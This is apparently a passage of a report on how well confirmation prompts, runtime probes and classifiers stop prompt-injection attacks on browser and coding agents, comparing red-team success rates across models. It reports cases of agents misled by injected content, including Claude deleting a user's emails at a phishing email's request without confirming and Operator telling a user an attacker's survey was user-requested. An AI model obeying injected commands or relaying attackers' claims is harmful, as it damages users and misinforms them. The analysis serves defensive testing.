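The rule treats h as fixed, but each request may lower it for later ones. In Anthropic's study, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the loss is $200 and an interruption costs $0.50, the value of p above which a request is worth making would rise from about 1.5% to 5% over the session.

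Besides taking a few seconds to answer, an extra request can therefore increase the expected loss from later ones. Suppose h falls steadily from 17% to 5% over 50 requests, which is 0.24 percentage points per request. If 50 more requests follow, each with a 1% chance of a $200 loss, one needless request at the start adds about $0.24 to the expected loss later. That is almost half of the request's direct cost of $0.50, and nobody notices it when the request appears. The calculation assumes that the requests cause the decline, which the study doesn't prove.

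Capping an agent's requests is one way to protect the user's attention. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on customer-service tasks with simulated users. Limiting agents to one to three questions per task reduced the burden on the user's attention by 36% to 73%, and the agents kept 86% to 94% of the task score they achieved with unlimited questions. Every question added to the measured burden, and questions that were hard to read or that the agent could have answered itself added more. Having the agent check each question against a record of the user's earlier answers reduced the burden by another 13%.

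The cap didn't apply to confirmations that the service's policy required, and a browser agent should make the same exception. In the study, an agent that had used up its questions went ahead without asking. If the cap covered payments, a hostile page could use it up by provoking pointless questions, then get the agent to buy something without confirmation. Limiting questions such as "Do you prefer blue or black?" is much safer and leaves the user more attention for the requests that matter.

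### Combining asking and refusing

If Operator's 92% rate of asking for confirmation and the testers' 13.6% refusal rate applied to the same harmful steps, confirmations would stop about 12.5% of those steps (0.92 × 0.136).

The 92% comes from browser tasks that OpenAI ran in January 2025, and the 13.6% comes from people approving commands in a coding tool more than a year later, so combining them doesn't give an estimate of how well Operator's confirmations worked.

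The calculation is more useful for comparing improvements. If the agent asked every time, the share of harmful steps stopped would rise only from 12.5% to 13.6%. If people refused twice as many harmful steps, it would rise to 25%. With figures like these, a developer would gain far more by making requests clearer and rarer than by getting the agent to make the 8% of requests it misses.

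## How well the layers stop injected commands

An attack on a browser agent can fail because the model ignores the injected command or because a runtime layer stops it, and a low attack success rate doesn't show which happened. To measure what the layers add, testers have to run the same model against the same attacks with the layers on and off, which the earliest trials didn't do.

### Operator and the first Claude extension

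In January 2025, OpenAI tested Operator on 31 scenarios that had each fooled an earlier version of its model. The agent was susceptible in 62% with no mitigations, 47% with written instructions alone, and 23% in its final form. These figures exclude the page monitor, so the improvement came entirely from the model and its instructions.

OpenAI then reviewed the remaining failures by hand and judged only one truly concerning. The monitor caught it, but a single case is very weak evidence of how often the monitor would stop an attack that the agent obeys.

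Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) reports a test of its browser extension on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Adding safeguards lowered the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. In a separate test of four attack types specific to browsers, such as commands in hidden form fields or a tab's title, the rate fell from 35.7% to 0%.

Anthropic's defences at the time included new instructions to the model, a block on some high-risk kinds of website, and classifiers it had begun to test. Anthropic didn't report a separate figure for any of them. It also ran every test in the extension's "autonomous mode", without the usual confirmations, so the results don't show how many more attacks a user might have stopped.

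### Safeguards that worked until the attacks improved

In November 2025, Anthropic published a comparison that separates the effect of the model from that of its safeguards. An automated attacker made 100 attempts in each test environment, trying and combining techniques already known to work. The table shows the attack success rate per attempt, counting only attacks that the model encountered.

| Model | Model alone | With the original safeguards | With improved safeguards |
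|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The original safeguards reduced the success rate by 5% to 22%, depending on the model. The improved ones reduced it by 80% to 86%, a bigger reduction than switching from Sonnet 4.5 to the more resistant Opus 4.5.

That gain didn't carry over to harder attacks. Anthropic's 2026 announcement *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a newer test using attacks from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. These attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 17.6% of the time without safeguards and 16.7% of the time with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had in November 2025. The safeguards cut the success rate by about one-twentieth, compared with more than four-fifths in the older test. They had probably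 learned to recognise the older attacker's techniques, and the professionals used different ones.

The newer models Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 resisted every attack in the older test without any probes or classifiers, so Anthropic retired the test.

### Browser tests with and without auto mode

The clearest browser results come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026. The test used 129 scenarios that Anthropic kept out of training and chose so that the agent would always see the attack. The attacker had ten attempts at each scenario, and a program checked whether the attack had worked.

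Anthropic ran the models in Claude Cowork, first with no safeguards and then with auto mode's probes and action classifier. These are the results with extended thinking, a setting that lets the model reason at length before it acts:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, auto mode | Scenarios with a success, auto mode |
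|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The results for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 are the best test of the layers, because these models often obeyed injected commands when they had no safeguards. About 406 of 1,290 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 without safeguards, and one succeeded with auto mode. This is strong evidence that runtime layers can stop attacks that a model would otherwise carry out. The Sonnet 5 results are weaker evidence, because only about 12 attempts succeeded without auto mode.

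The test doesn't show how much each layer contributed. Cowork always uses probes, so the "no safeguards" condition exists only in testing, and Anthropic gives no browser result for the probes alone. In computer use, where the model operates a graphical interface directly, the probes alone lowered Opus 4.8's attack success rate only from 7.14% to 5.11%. That result and the poor performance of the November 2025 safeguards suggest that the action classifier accounted for most of the safeguards' effect in the browser test. But the probes may be better at detecting attacks on web pages than in computer use.

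Anthropic's announcement for Claude in Chrome gives similar results. No attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5 when both layers were on. Attacks against Fable 5 succeeded 0.3% of the time, and only in scenarios that Anthropic considered low-severity.

Attackers outside these tests have done better. In August, Willison (2026) relayed a report from Johann Rehberger, the researcher who had earlier got past Operator's defences, of an attack on Claude Code that beat auto mode about 80% of the time with Opus 5. This was a single attack on a coding agent, so it doesn't contradict the browser results. It does show that a new attack can work most of the time against defences that stopped everything in a company's own test.

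Anthropic has also released newer models since July, including Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, whose *System Card* (2026) dates from September.

In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that resistance to injected commands from its automated attacker rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI attributes the improvement to training against that kind of attacker. The card's robustness section doesn't include a browser test that compares results with and without safeguards.

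In another OpenAI test, an agent doing a browsing task could reach a simulated message board with posts urging it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the posts' instructions in 52% of runs, and Astra followed them in none. Both results are good evidence that the model has improved, but they don't show what a monitor or user confirmation would add.

### The Trajectory Labs trial

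Anthropic also commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on July 17, 2026. The company withheld its 72 scenarios from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. In some scenarios the agent received the injected command as text from a tool, and in others it had to operate a browser through screenshots.

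| Agent | Without the automated check | With the automated check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% (Full Access) | 5.83% (Auto-review) |
| Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average (permissions bypassed) | 0% (auto mode) |

For Sol, successful attempts fell from 137 to 42 out of 720, a 69% reduction. The model and the attacks were the same in both runs, so the improvement came from the runtime layers. Auto-review may not account for the whole reduction, because Full Access also removes Codex's sandbox. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which could change the result.

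For Claude, the trial mainly shows how well the models resist attacks by themselves. The average attack success rate of 0.09% across three models works out to two successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing to stop, so the trial provides little evidence of what it adds. The browser results for Opus 4.8 are much better evidence of that.

Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the comparison. An attacker who optimised attacks against the models in the trial would probably do better.

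Both agents also used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs built, so the trial didn't test the safeguards in either company's own browser extension. These percentages are therefore limited evidence for choosing between those extensions.

The true success rate could be above zero even if no attack succeeded in testing. If all 720 attempts were independent, the upper end of a 95% interval would be about 0.4%. But ten attempts at one scenario are likely to have similar results, so it is safer to count scenarios. With no successes in 72 scenarios, the upper end is 1 − 0.05^(1/72), or about 4%. For the 129 browser scenarios, it is about 2.3%. These limits apply only to attacks like those tested.

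### Why repeated attempts matter

An attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, measures the risk from repeated attempts with a benchmark drawn from public competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these competitions, and its authors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The benchmark covers coding, computer use and other tools, so it isn't specific to browsing.

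OpenAI reports that, across 1,810 of these attacks, the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra. It tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled and gives no figure without them, so the lower rate could come from the model, the safeguards or both.

Anthropic's card for Opus 5 uses an earlier set of 1,130 attacks, on which Sol's figure was 20.0%, so Astra's 8.5% is not comparable with the Claude figures in that card. The card also gives some success rates for a single attempt, which can be used to see how the risk grows with repeated attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^15.

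| Model | Success in 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts | Within 15, if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

The measured risk grew more slowly than the formula predicts, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so repeated attempts tend to succeed in the same ones. Even so, 15 attempts raised the attacker's chances by a factor of six to eleven.

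Safeguards can look much better when testers count the share of attempts that succeed than when they count the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeds. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

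The Opus 5 card shows the same thing more clearly. In its computer-use test, the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. The probes reduced the share of successful attempts against Opus 4.8 by 28%, but the attacker still broke eight scenarios, compared with seven without the probes, a difference probably due to chance. The probes did better in coding, where the number of broken scenarios fell from 23 to 15 out of 40.

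Trajectory Labs' result for Sol is hard to interpret for the same reason. The 42 successes with Auto-review could have come from as few as five of the 72 scenarios or as many as 42. A company could fix five weak spots one by one, but successes in 42 scenarios would suggest a general weakness.

Anthropic points out that its tests give attackers unusual advantages. Real attackers usually don't know exactly what system they face, and every failed attempt makes detection more likely. This is a fair point about attackers who have to send a new message each time, but it applies less to the hidden shoe review, which stays on the page.

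### Why miss rates can't simply be multiplied

Suppose a shop page carries 1,000 different injected commands. The agent would obey 200 of them, and a page monitor and an action check would each miss 100. Multiplying the three rates (20% × 10% × 10%) gives 0.2%, so two commands should get through.

Multiplying the miss rates works only if the layers' failures are unrelated. Suppose 50 of the commands are disguised as routine shipping corrections, and all 50 get past the agent, the monitor and the check. Then at least 50 attacks succeed, which is at least 25 times as many as before, even though each layer's miss rate is the same.

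Chen and colleagues' test of their page monitor allows a rough check, on real commands, of whether the monitor's misses are unrelated to the agent's failures. Without the monitor, the original commands succeeded in 4.0% of 1,024 tasks. The monitor missed 5.5% of the pages carrying them. If the misses and failures were unrelated, about 0.2% of attacks, or roughly two, would have succeeded with the monitor on. The measured rate was 1.4%, or about 14, so the commands that got past the monitor were about six times as likely to fool the agent as the average command.

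Failures could overlap in this way for several reasons. A command disguised as ordinary page content can get past both the monitor and the agent. The agent and the layers may also be similar models with similar weaknesses. And an attacker who can practise will search for text that gets past all the layers at once.

A layer's effect can also depend on the model it protects. In the coding tests for the Opus 5 card, probes reduced the share of successful attempts by 70% for Opus 4.8 with extended thinking, 68% for Opus 5 and only 9% for Mythos 5. Some of the variation is chance, since few attacks succeeded against the newer models, but a developer can't assume that a reduction measured on one model will hold for another.

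Anthropic says that auto mode's two layers "fail independently" because the probes act on incoming data and the classifier on outgoing actions. This separation should help, but it doesn't guarantee that their failures are unrelated. The probe could miss an injected instruction to change a delivery address because the text is polite and plausible, and the classifier could allow the change because entering an address is a normal part of online shopping.

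Testing the claim would require running the same attacks with neither layer, with each layer alone, and with both. Anthropic's browser results include only the runs with neither layer and with both. The near-zero rate with both layers is what matters to users, but it doesn't show that the layers fail independently, and it is little help in predicting what would happen if an attacker learned to beat one layer.

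A person can miss the same injected commands as an automated check. Anthropic's paid testers were less likely to refuse the commands that its automated check had missed than the ones it had caught.

### Commands that look like part of the task

An injected command may not trigger a confirmation if it seems to be part of the user's request. Anthropic found an example while testing its first browser extension. A user had asked Claude to process an inbox, and one email, which appeared to come from the user's employer, asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and said no further confirmation was needed. Claude deleted the user's emails without asking for confirmation and said the security team had requested this.

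A confirmation policy covers actions like deleting emails, but it failed here because Claude treated the attacker's email as permission. Anthropic says that its later safeguards stop this attack and that Claude now recognises the email as likely phishing.

Even when the agent asks for confirmation, its request can repeat the attacker's claims. In an example from Operator's system card, the user tells the agent to check their email, and one message contains a request to complete a survey. Operator stops and asks before opening the link, and OpenAI presents this as a successful defence. But Operator tells the user that the email is "from you" and contains a survey "that you requested me to complete". A user who trusts that description might well say yes.

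A false belief can therefore keep the agent from asking for confirmation, or distort the request if it does ask. This is another reason an approval card should not rely on the agent's description.

### No test with real users under attack

The published attack success rates don't measure the effect of user confirmation, the only layer that depends on a person, because none of these trials showed real users a confirmation prompt triggered by an injected command. Anthropic tested its first extension in autonomous mode. Trajectory Labs compared agents that skipped approval with agents supervised by an automated check, and Anthropic's browser test made much the same comparison. OpenAI measured how often the model was susceptible across 31 scenarios.

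Anthropic's study of paid testers comes closest in size, but no hostile page had influenced the agent, so the testers didn't see the plausible explanations a misled agent might give. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers judged requests the researchers had prepared. Simulated approvers, like those in the tests of trusted approval cards, follow whatever rule the researchers give them.

OpenAI has measured how often its agents ask for confirmation, but mainly on tasks without an attacker. The studies of how often users refuse used requests from other sources. Either rate could be quite different on a hostile page. Users may refuse less often if the agent passes on the attacker's explanation. But a request to forward a private email during a shoe purchase might be strange enough to make even a distracted user stop.

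In a direct test, researchers would give people an ordinary errand, have a live agent read a page with an injected command, and randomly assign some participants to a version without confirmations. They would need fake accounts and harmless stand-ins for the attacker's goal, which trials of agents already use. They would also have to keep hostile pages rare so that participants don't come to expect them.
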